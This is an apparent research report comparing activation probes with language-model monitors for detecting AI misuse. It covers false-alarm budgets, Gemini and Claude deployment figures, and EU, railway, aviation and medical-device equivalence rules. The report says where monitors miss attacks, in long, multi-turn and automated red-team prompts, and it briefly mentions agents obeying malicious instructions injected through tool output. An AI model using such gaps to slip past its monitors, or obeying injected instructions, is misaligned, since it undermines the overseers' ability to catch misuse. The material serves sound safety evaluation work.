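Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. But on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, about 99 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

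AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that no team could use in practice. Two hypothetical monitors both have an AUROC of 0.90. The first gives 80 percent of harmful conversations a higher score than any harmless one, but scores the other 20 percent no differently from harmless ones. The second spreads all harmful conversations evenly among the highest-scoring fifth of harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the first monitor catches about 80 percent of harmful conversations and the second catches 5 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the second catches all of them and the first catches 84 percent. The first would be much better for blocking users directly, and the second would be better for choosing which conversations to review further.

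The high-stakes study contains a real example of this. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55 percent. The prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama also caught more than the probes at this rate, despite having a lower AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

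One remedy is to measure performance only at low false-alarm rates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used a version of AUROC that covers rates from 0.1 to 10 percent on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the lowest rates. By this measure, their better probes scored between two separate classifiers that use about 2 and 9 percent as much computation as the main model. They also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier. This took more computation than a probe but performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25 percent to the computation.

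### When the inputs change

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to do the same job. Their overall error figure weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security less than half as heavily as a missed attack. The overall error was 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21 percent for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.64 percent for the probe they selected, and 3.71 percent for the small Flash-Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The error bars were wide, and the researchers set no margin for calling the techniques comparable.

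The separate results differ much more than the overall figures. The table compares Flash with two probes trained only on short prompts, the selected probe and an older design.

| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Older probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
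| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 87.9% |
| Missed attacks over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% | 35.9% |
| Missed attacks from automated red-teaming | 20.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

The selected probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash in the last two rows but raised half as many false alarms on harmless security questions. On a million ordinary short prompts, the probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms and Flash about 3,000. Whether the probe is a good replacement therefore depends on which errors matter most to the developer.

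The older probe failed on long prompts because a short harmful passage has little effect on a score averaged over a long text. Even so, its overall error of 3.53 percent was lower than Flash-Lite's. The selected probe averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. Using the highest score can cause false alarms, as in one experimental design that caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82 percent of ordinary long ones. Training on long prompts also helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

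### Using the probe as a first filter

These results better support giving the probe part of the language model's job than replacing the language model entirely. In Kramár and colleagues' combined system, the probe decides the clear cases and Flash decides the uncertain ones. One version had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars again overlapped. McKenzie and colleagues found that a combination could match several of their language-model monitors at a half to a third of the cost, but none of their combinations beat the strongest monitor. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea within a single probe, which does extra calculations only when its first answer is uncertain.

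The cost of a two-stage system is easy to estimate:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. If the probe adds 0.1 percent to the main model's computation, the second stage adds 25 percent when it runs, and 5.5 percent of traffic reaches it, the total added computation is about 1.5 percent.

Combining a probe with a language-model monitor can improve detection as well as save money. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then tested the monitors on about 7,000 red-team conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe almost matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaging their scores worked much better than either alone. The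 probe's scores correlated less with that classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe makes different mistakes.

The same test shows that two monitors with the same overall false-alarm rate can affect users differently. The probe and the language model had equal false-alarm rates on WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. A developer who replaced the language model with the probe would therefore block more legitimate work by scientists.

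### Setting the alarm budget first

Two papers from October 2026 compare monitors by what they catch within a fixed limit on false alarms. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) sets each threshold using one group of harmless cases, then keeps it unchanged when testing on another. The threshold must give 95 percent confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the limit.

Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms within a budget requires a minimum number of harmless cases, for the same reason that a test without failures can rule out only fairly high failure rates. Even if the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among the harmless cases, a budget of 5 percent requires at least 59 of them. A budget of 1 percent requires 299, and a budget of 0.01 percent, which still allows 100 false alarms per million conversations, requires about 30,000.

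Gao applied this method to data from the high-stakes study. The table shows the share of high-stakes conversations that each monitor caught.

| Monitor | AUROC | Caught with a 5% budget | Caught with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text classifier | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| Probe | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
| Both combined | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |

The probe and the text classifier have almost the same AUROC, but the probe caught 12 points more with the smaller budget and 2 points less with the larger one. Neither difference is statistically significant. The clearest result is the combination's gain over the text classifier alone with a 5 percent budget, which has a 95 percent interval of 15 to 43 points. The text classifier uses only words and is much weaker than a good language model, so this experiment doesn't show whether a probe can replace such a model.

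In another of Gao's tests, monitors had to predict whether AI agents would obey malicious instructions they had read in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases with a 5 percent false-alarm budget. Thresholds can also stop working when conditions change. A second probe with a 10 percent budget flagged 18.7 percent of harmless cases. The test was small and used a single 7-billion-parameter model, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they do.

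The budget also depends on what counts as one case. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps in a task, it will interrupt about 40 percent of harmless tasks. Reporting false alarms per message can therefore make a monitor for agents look far less disruptive than it is.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 set-ups of language-model monitors on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts, allowing false alarms on at most 10 percent of harmless ones. They didn't test probes, but their results show how a comparison can mislead even when both monitors are language models. One monitor judged the whole conversation, and the other read the same text but judged only the agent's latest action. When users spread a harmful goal over several requests, the first monitor had an AUROC of 0.960 and caught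 96 percent of harmful transcripts, while the second had an AUROC of 0.952 and caught 94 percent.

The researchers then counted only alarms that came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that carried out the goal. The first monitor raised such an alarm in 17 percent of harmful transcripts and the second in 43 percent. Most of the other alarms came before the agent had done anything harmful. The gap between the monitors was larger when the harmful instructions came from a tool. In that case, the second monitor had an AUROC of 0.985, while the first had an AUROC of 0.521, little better than guessing, and a false-alarm rate that never fell below 63 percent.

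A 10 percent budget would allow 100,000 false alarms per million conversations in the earlier example, so a monitor that does well on this benchmark may still be unusable on live traffic.

Pramod and colleagues also explain that a language-model monitor's cost depends on how many tokens it reads and writes, and that some monitors reread the whole conversation after every message. If a conversation has 20 messages of 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads it once processes 2,000 tokens, while one that rereads it after every message processes 21,000. A comparison at fixed cost should include these repeated readings, although developers can make them cheaper by storing earlier calculations. A probe can instead update a running score as each token arrives.

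### What deployment adds

Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work, but the error rates they report come from test sets. Anthropic has published some figures from real traffic. In December 2025, it ran a two-stage system on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a language-model classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.

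An earlier version of this system used a small language model as the first stage, so here a probe did replace a language model, though only in part. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the new system needed about an eighth of the computation. But it flagged 0.050 percent of real traffic, while the earlier version flagged 0.036 percent, a difference of about 140 conversations per million.

Red-teamers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, and five in the earlier system in 569,000 attempts. The new system's lower rate is weak evidence that it is more robust. If attempts are independent and the two systems are equally robust, red-teamers would have about a 48 percent chance of finding no more than one weakness in 198,000 attempts. The comparison is also weaker because the systems protected different Claude models.

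Developers can use data from deployment to correct estimates made in tests. One of Anthropic's classifiers, set to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, flagged only 0.038 percent of the company's own traffic. Developers can also learn how much a monitor costs at busy times, which users it interrupts most, and whether its alarm rate changes as people start using the model differently.

An alarm rate doesn't show how many alarms are correct. A monitor that flags 0.05 percent of a million conversations raises 500 alarms. If only 100 of those conversations are harmful, at least 400 of the alarms are false. Reviewers can find the false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but they can't find the misuse the monitor missed that way. Suppose they confirm 90 alarms. The monitor caught 90 percent of the misuse if there were 100 harmful conversations, but only 9 percent if there were 1,000, and its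 records would look the same in both cases. If confirmed alarms fall after a new monitor replaces the old one, misuse may have become rarer or the new monitor may be missing more of it.

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations helps only if the monitor misses many harmful ones. If it missed 910 in a million conversations, a sample of 10,000 would contain about nine of them, but if it missed ten, the sample would probably contain none.

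A developer can get better evidence for a replacement by running both monitors on the same traffic for a while and having people review everything that either one flags. If the old monitor catches 80 harmful conversations and the new one catches 78, the developer knows the new one caught two fewer without having to know how many both missed. This comparison depends on the reviewers recognising harm, and the developer can only make it while still paying to run the old monitor.

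## Equivalence rules in law and other industries

A developer that replaces a safety technique may have to convince a regulator as well as its own engineers. The European Union's AI Act has rules on equivalence. They are new and almost untested, but railways, aviation and medicine have used similar rules for decades.

### "At least equivalent" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and for general-purpose models. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the technical detail. If they refuse the job, miss the deadline or produce inadequate standards, the European Commission can write its own "common specifications". Companies that follow these are presumed to meet the requirements the specifications cover.

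Companies may also choose not to follow the common specifications, but according to the European Commission's *Article 41*, they must then "duly justify" that their technical solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". This most naturally means that they have to match the protection the specifications would have given. But the article sets no endpoint or margin and doesn't describe what evidence would be good enough.

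The specification used as the reference can also change. If a member state thinks a specification falls short of the Act's requirements, the Commission has to assess the complaint and may amend the text. The Commission must repeal a specification once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted any common specifications under the Act by early December 2026. It has to consult an advisory forum when drafting them, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the forum adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November. Harmonised standards are also late. One on quality management appeared in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión de* (2026), but CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical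 standards* gives April 2027 as the date for several others. The Commission is drafting guidelines to cover the gap. Common specifications may still follow, since *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, finds the Commission increasingly inclined to use them in other areas of product law.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 41. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the list of changes skips from Article 40 to Article 42. The amendments postpone the duties that Article 41 would help companies meet. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

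The amendments add a second equivalence rule, under which the Commission compares one law with another. It may limit some of the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products if another EU product law already gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection", as long as the change does not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which requirements companies can skip.

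### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced models can also follow a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its signatories, listed in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deals with equivalence in three places.

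The most relevant passage for someone replacing a technique is in the recitals, the statements of principle at the start. The signatories agree that if a developer can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient alternative means, others should consider adopting the innovation. This applies to a developer who wants to replace a compute-heavy monitor with a probe that needs little compute. But a recital is not a commitment, and this one gives no test for whether outcomes are equal or superior. Under another recital, which is stricter about older methods, developers should use at least the state of the art unless a less advanced technique can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

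The chapter's rules on computer security come closer to a working test for techniques. They list security measures and state the objective of each. For example, companies should encrypt stored model parameters to prevent unauthorised access. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, and it must explain to the EU's AI Office how it does so. This is easier to apply than Article 41 because the objective is stated separately from the method. But the alternative only has to achieve the objective, so a company could replace a very strong measure with a merely adequate one.

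The chapter has no matching rule for safety techniques. It gives examples, including input and output filters and training a model to refuse requests, but doesn't require any particular one. Red-teaming is likewise one example in a list of evaluation methods. A developer who replaces it has to show only that the evaluations are still appropriate, rigorous and at least state of the art, not that the replacement is equally good. If the new technique materially changes how a released model behaves, the developer has to repeat the full risk assessment before releasing the change.

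### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code's most detailed equivalence rule, in Appendix 2, lets a developer skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

To serve as the reference, a model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also have enough information about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

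The new model then has to pass three tests:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

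The developer also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, but Appendix 2 gives no figure.

A model that passes doesn't need independent outside evaluators before release. The developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model is similarly safe on every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report, which otherwise apply to its most capable models. The developer must still explain to the AI Office how both the reference model and the new one meet the criteria.

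A reference can lose its status, for example if its risks turn out to be unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or carry out all the duties it had skipped. This is a useful protection, but the newer model can stay on sale in the meantime with less outside scrutiny than it would otherwise get.

The tests in Appendix 2 compare models, not safety techniques. But the Code treats the same model with different safeguards as different versions, and a comparison is always between single versions. A developer could therefore compare a chatbot screened by a language-model monitor with the same chatbot screened by a probe. The benchmarks in the second test measure what a model can do, so the two versions would get nearly the same scores even if the probe missed twice as many dangerous requests as the monitor. The outcome would then depend on the third test,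 which covers only known differences, and a developer who had hardly tested the probe would know of few.

Nobody seems to have publicly relied on Appendix 2 or the "equal or superior" recital since the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Developers could have prepared to do so with a template safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, which has a section on similarly safe or safer models. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody uses the rule, because developers send their justifications to the AI Office and don't have to publish summaries for models that qualify.

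Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the Office is enforcing definitions of safety that companies partly set themselves and that are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy of their choices, such as when to stop testing. The Code requires signatories to record key decisions and show them to the Office on request, so the Office, but not the public, could already ask how a developer had decided that two models were similarly safe.

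### Railways: a reference that would still pass today

European railway law has a more demanding version of the same idea. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company that plans a significant change to a railway has to list the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can show this by following an accepted code of practice, estimating the risk directly, or comparing the new system with a similar one.

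A reference system must already have proven acceptably safe in use, and safe enough that it would still qualify for approval today. It must also be similar to the new system in its functions and interfaces, operating conditions, and environment. If the new system matches it, the company can treat the risks the reference system covers as acceptable and adopt its safety requirements.

Where the new system differs, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference or one of the other two methods. If the company can't show this, it has to add safety measures. Suppose a new signalling system does the same job as an old one but sends its messages by radio instead of cable. The old system's safety record supports claims about the unchanged functions, but the company needs separate evidence about lost or forged radio messages.

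An independent assessment body checks how the company applied the process and writes a report. After the change, the company must monitor whether its safety measures work, and authorities can restrict or revoke a vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle turns out to be unsafe.

Requiring that the reference would still qualify today is especially valuable, because matching an unsafe reference is little evidence of safety. The EU's AI Code is more lenient and lets a model qualify as a reference partly because it was on the market before July 2025.

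France uses a broader principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as requiring a new guided transport system to be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one. French law applies a very similar rule to metros and trams, which covers passengers, staff and other people. Approved independent experts assess the company's safety file before the authorities decide.

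The word "globally" allows trade-offs. A driverless metro might create a new risk of trapping passengers in doors but prevent more deaths from drivers passing red signals. GAMAB would allow this if the overall risk was no higher, whereas the method in Regulation 402/2013 assesses each hazard separately. GAMAB is reasonable when the harms are of the same kind and engineers can count them in the same units, such as deaths per year. It would be much harder to apply to an AI safeguard that made a model less helpful with weapons but more sycophantic.

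No controlled study supports either rule. European railways are very safe, but they have also improved their signalling, brakes and level crossings, so accident figures can't show how much the equivalence rules contributed.

### Aviation: making up for a rule that a design doesn't meet

US aviation regulators usually compare a new design with a written safety rule instead of an older product. Under section 21.21 of the federal aviation regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an aircraft that doesn't comply with a rule if other factors compensate and provide "an equivalent level of safety".

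The manufacturer and the FAA work through the question in a document called an issue paper. If the FAA agrees, it records its finding in a memorandum that names the rule, describes how the design departs from it, lists the compensating features and explains why they are enough. The FAA publishes these memoranda, so other manufacturers and the public can see what it has accepted.

Thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, show how such a finding works. The rule requires that an airliner can keep flying and land safely if a reverser deploys in the air. In 1991, a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Boeing had earlier shown in flight tests that pilots could control the aircraft after such a deployment, but it ran those tests at a much lower speed.

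For several later airliners, the FAA instead let manufacturers add locks and show that deployment in flight was "extremely improbable", which the agency generally takes to mean about once in a billion flight hours. One method shows that an aircraft can survive a failure and the other shows that the failure will almost never happen, but they can be compared because both bear on the chance of losing an aircraft. A developer who wants to replace red-teaming with an interpretability check would similarly need to link both kinds of evidence to the same harm.

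The FAA can also act after approval. It can order changes to every aircraft of a type, and suspend or revoke a certificate.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer relies on similarity. Boeing certified it as a modified version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, under separate rules from those for equivalent-safety findings. The new version included MCAS, software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS and that the FAA had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing's own employees. The regulator didn't properly understand the most dangerous difference between the new aircraft and the old one, and the people assessing its safety weren't independent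 enough.

### Medical devices: equivalent to what?

The US system for medical devices has produced much more evidence about how equivalence rules fail. Since 1976, a company has been able to sell many kinds of device without a full review if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. This route is known as 510(k), after a section of the law.

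The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it qualifies. If the technology differs, the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA judges the claim and can ask for clinical data, but most applications don't include any.

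The original predicates were devices on sale before the 1976 law took effect, and most of them had never gone through a safety review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court observed that the process was concerned with equivalence, not safety. The law rules out predicates that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded, but a device that its manufacturer recalled voluntarily can still be a predicate, and most recalls are voluntary.

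DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, is the best-known failure. DePuy didn't have to run a clinical trial before selling it in the United States. In 2010 the company recalled its ASR hips, which surgeons had implanted in about 93,000 people worldwide. In British records, about 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, when the British benchmark was no more than 10 percent in ten years.

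In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's claims of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the early metal-on-metal hips in this chain had already fallen out of use because they failed too often. Nobody had tested in patients whether the ASR XL's combination of features was safe. This is a real case of creep, made worse because many of the comparisons didn't measure patients' outcomes. The FDA didn't require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

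### What the recall figures show

In a 2011 paper in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined the 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009, those where the FDA thought the device could seriously injure or kill people. Of the recalled devices, 71 percent had come through the 510(k) route, 19 percent had passed the full review, and 7 percent had been exempt from review.

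The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and gives full approval to only a few dozen new ones, so we would expect most recalls to involve 510(k) devices even if they were no more dangerous. The 80 recalls over five years amount to roughly one for every 190 clearances.

Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, studied the same period and told Congress that fewer than 0.5 percent of 510(k) submissions had led to a recall of the most serious kind. He also found that many recalls resulted from problems that arose after release, such as manufacturing errors, which a stricter review might not have caught. Supporters of the system also argue that it lets companies make small improvements quickly. If every new version of a catheter needed a large trial, patients might have to use the older, worse one for years.

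These are good arguments against judging the system by its share of recalls. But a low recall rate is a limited measure of safety, because a recall depends on someone noticing the problem, and the ASR recall counts once however many people had the implant. An expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the safety of 510(k) devices couldn't be established from the available data. The committee stressed that it was not calling the devices unsafe, but it recommended replacing the 510(k) route because equivalence to an unreviewed predicate can't establish safety.

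In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Kadakia and colleagues looked at medical devices cleared on the basis of a reference device, or predicate. Devices whose predicate had a recall of the most serious kind were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, so the bad predicate may not have caused the later failure. But the finding suggests that a regulator should look at a reference's record before accepting a claim of equivalence to it.

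In draft guidance in 2023, the FDA encouraged companies to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Since 2019, it has also let makers of some well-understood devices avoid the risk of creep by meeting fixed performance criteria instead of comparing their product directly with a predicate.

### What a rule for AI techniques could borrow

The railway and aviation rules share four features. They start from a named reference that is trusted for known reasons, require the company to list the differences from it, have someone independent make the decision, and let authorities withdraw approval. The table compares these rules with the device rules and Appendix 2 of the AI Code.

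| System | Reference | Treatment of differences | Who judges | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European railways | A similar system, proven in use, that would still win approval | Each one needs its own evidence | An independent assessment body, before authorities authorise the system | Authorities can restrict or revoke authorisation |
| US aviation | The safety level of a written rule | The FAA records each departure and what compensates for it | The FAA, partly through manufacturers' staff | The FAA can order changes or ground aircraft |
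| US medical devices | Any eligible device on the market, even with a poor record | The company compares the two devices, often without clinical data | The FDA | A voluntarily recalled device can remain a predicate |
| AI Code, Appendix 2 | A model that passed a full assessment or predates the Code | The developer considers the differences it knows about | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office | The developer has six months to find a new reference or meet all duties |

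The table can't prove that these features cause good outcomes, because the industries differ in too many other ways, but the failures fit the pattern. The ASR XL had predecessors with poor records. The 737 MAX differed from earlier 737s in an important way that the regulator didn't understand, and the regulator relied too heavily on the manufacturer when judging the plane.

Appendix 2 handles the loss of a reference better than the device rules do. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has to reconsider every model that depended on it, whereas medical devices normally stay on the market after the device they used as a predicate is recalled. The Code also makes long chains harder, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it probably doesn't qualify.

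Its main weakness is that the developer itself decides whether a model is similarly safe, and deciding that it is removes the outside evaluators who would be most likely to notice a mistake. The AI Office can question the decision, but it may not learn of it until the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the office lets the developer send an interim report first. When a developer changes its safety technique, the Code could require outside evaluation until evaluators had tested the new technique against the old one, and waive the requirement only for later models that used the same technique.

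## The case that no common metric exists

Equivalence rules like those in the EU's AI Code assume that two techniques, or two models, can be placed on the same scale of safety. A sceptic would say that no such scale exists for most pairs of AI safety techniques. If so, the claim that a new technique is "at least as good" as the standard one has no definite meaning, and a larger sample or a better judge wouldn't fix that.

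### Different failures and different harms

Safety techniques often deal with different failures. A red team finds out what a determined attacker can get from a model, an interpretability check looks for faults that the model's replies don't reveal, and a filter blocks requests regardless of how the model would have replied. It makes little sense to ask which of these is better, because they do different jobs. Even similar techniques can differ in this way. In AuditBench, two ways of questioning the same models had similar success rates but caught different faults.

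Safety also has several dimensions, and people haven't agreed on how to weigh them against each other. For instance, there is no accepted figure for how many flattering replies are as bad as one successful cyberattack.

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, faced this problem when they compared two language models for use in public services (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *When No Benchmark Exists*). They tested Borealis, a Norwegian model, against Google's Gemma 3 in 36 scenarios, running each one ten times. A larger language model questioned both models and graded each conversation from 0, a critical failure, to 4. The table shows how Borealis differed from Gemma, in percentage points. A minus sign in the last two columns means Borealis had fewer critical failures.

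| Model size, in parameters | Average score | Critical failures, all scenarios | Critical failures, Language category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8 | −2.5 | +3.8 |
| 4 billion | +14.2 | −23.9 | No higher |
| 12 billion | +7.0 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| 27 billion | +6.0 | −7.5 | +3.8 |

Borealis did better overall at every size, though its lead in average score at the smallest size was within the variation between runs. But it had more critical failures in the Language category at three of the four sizes. Finn Schwall, one of the researchers, says in Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, "One single number cannot tell this story." The Language gaps are small, however. Each model had 360 conversations in total, so a gap of 3.8 points in one category is fewer than 14 conversations.

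The outcomes that matter most are also too rare to measure by testing, since even a test with no failures can rule out only fairly high failure rates. Developers therefore compare techniques on milder, more common harms, and the sceptic doubts that these results predict the rare outcomes well.

Any score that two techniques share is also likely to leave out what one of them does best. Suppose a developer scores a red team and an interpretability check by how many known faults each detects. That score doesn't measure the red team's ability to invent new attacks or the check's ability to explain why a fault occurs. The choice of score may therefore determine which technique appears better. Chouldechova and colleagues, who argue that many published attack success rates are not comparable, make a similar point about medicine. A new treatment that helps more patients survive for three years isn't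 necessarily superior, because side effects, cost and access may matter too.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have studied the same problem in choices between very different goods. Many call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The main argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced and Joseph Raz later used.

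Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, explains it with a choice of career. Suppose a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher are so well matched that neither seems better. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The improved legal career is better than the original one, but it doesn't seem to follow that it is better than the philosophical career. If the two careers had been exactly equal, this would have to follow, because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. In general terms:

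1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

Suppose a safety board compares a month of red-teaming with an interpretability check and concludes that neither is better. Extending the red-teaming by a day would improve it, but the board probably wouldn't say that the extra day makes it better than the check. If it wouldn't, it shouldn't call the original month of red-teaming and the check equal.

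Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. A would clearly be better than B with enough hours of red-teaming, and clearly worse with almost none. Suppose a single extra hour can't take A from worse than B to better. Then at some number of hours in between, A is neither better nor worse than B. The two can't be equal there, because half an hour more would make A better and half an hour less would make it worse, so a single hour would take A from worse to better. This resembles the puzzle about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but Chang argues that it isn't just a product of vague words.

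Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. Some conclude that there is no fact about how A and B compare. Others think that one is better or they are equal, but we don't know which. Still others think the word "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Chang argues that A and B may be "on a par", a fourth way for things to compare besides better, worse and equal.

Ignorance is a more likely explanation in AI safety than in some of Chang's examples, such as the choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. If you have tasted both and neither tastes better to you, it is hard for anyone else to say that you are wrong. But a safety board can be wrong about how many attacks will succeed next year. If the board cares about only one quantity, such as expected deaths, then either one technique is better or they are equal, even if nobody can find out which. Ordinary statistical uncertainty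 produces the same pattern, because in a small trial neither technique may be significantly better than the other, and a slightly improved version of one may still not be significantly better than the other. Real incommensurability is more plausible when the board cares about several kinds of harm.

The argument also doesn't show that different techniques are never comparable. Chang notes that it is usually easy to compare a superb example of one kind of thing with a pitiful example of another. A skilled red team, for instance, is better than an interpretability tool that flags models at random. A lack of common units doesn't always prevent a ranking either. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post about training on human feedback, gives the example that cheese clearly tastes better than chalk, though the two differ in many ways. Chang also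 says that every comparison has to be in some respect, so a developer who claims that a technique is "at least as good" has to say what it is at least as good at.

### "Not worse" is weaker than "at least as good"

A developer might try to use the sceptic's argument to support a replacement, reasoning that if nobody can rank the two techniques, the new one isn't worse and so must be at least as good.

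Showing that a new technique is not worse than the standard one doesn't show that it is at least as good. Chang distinguishes positive relations, which describe how two things are related, from negative ones, which only describe how they are not. "At least as good as" is positive, while "not worse than" is negative and is true of any two things that nobody could compare even with full information. With numbers the two phrases mean the same thing, because a failure rate that isn't above 5 percent must be 5 percent or less. The difference therefore doesn't matter in a non-inferiority test on a single endpoint, but it does matter when someone goes on to make a claim about overall safety. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a comparative argument fails if it concludes only that the two techniques can't be ranked.

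Choosing the new technique may still be reasonable. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between two standards for a justified choice. Optimisation requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative, while maximisation requires only that it be no worse than any of them. A developer could adopt the new technique under maximisation, but should then give the real reason, such as lower cost, and not claim equal safety. The developer could also argue directly that the system is safe enough with the new technique, which doesn't require ranking the two techniques.

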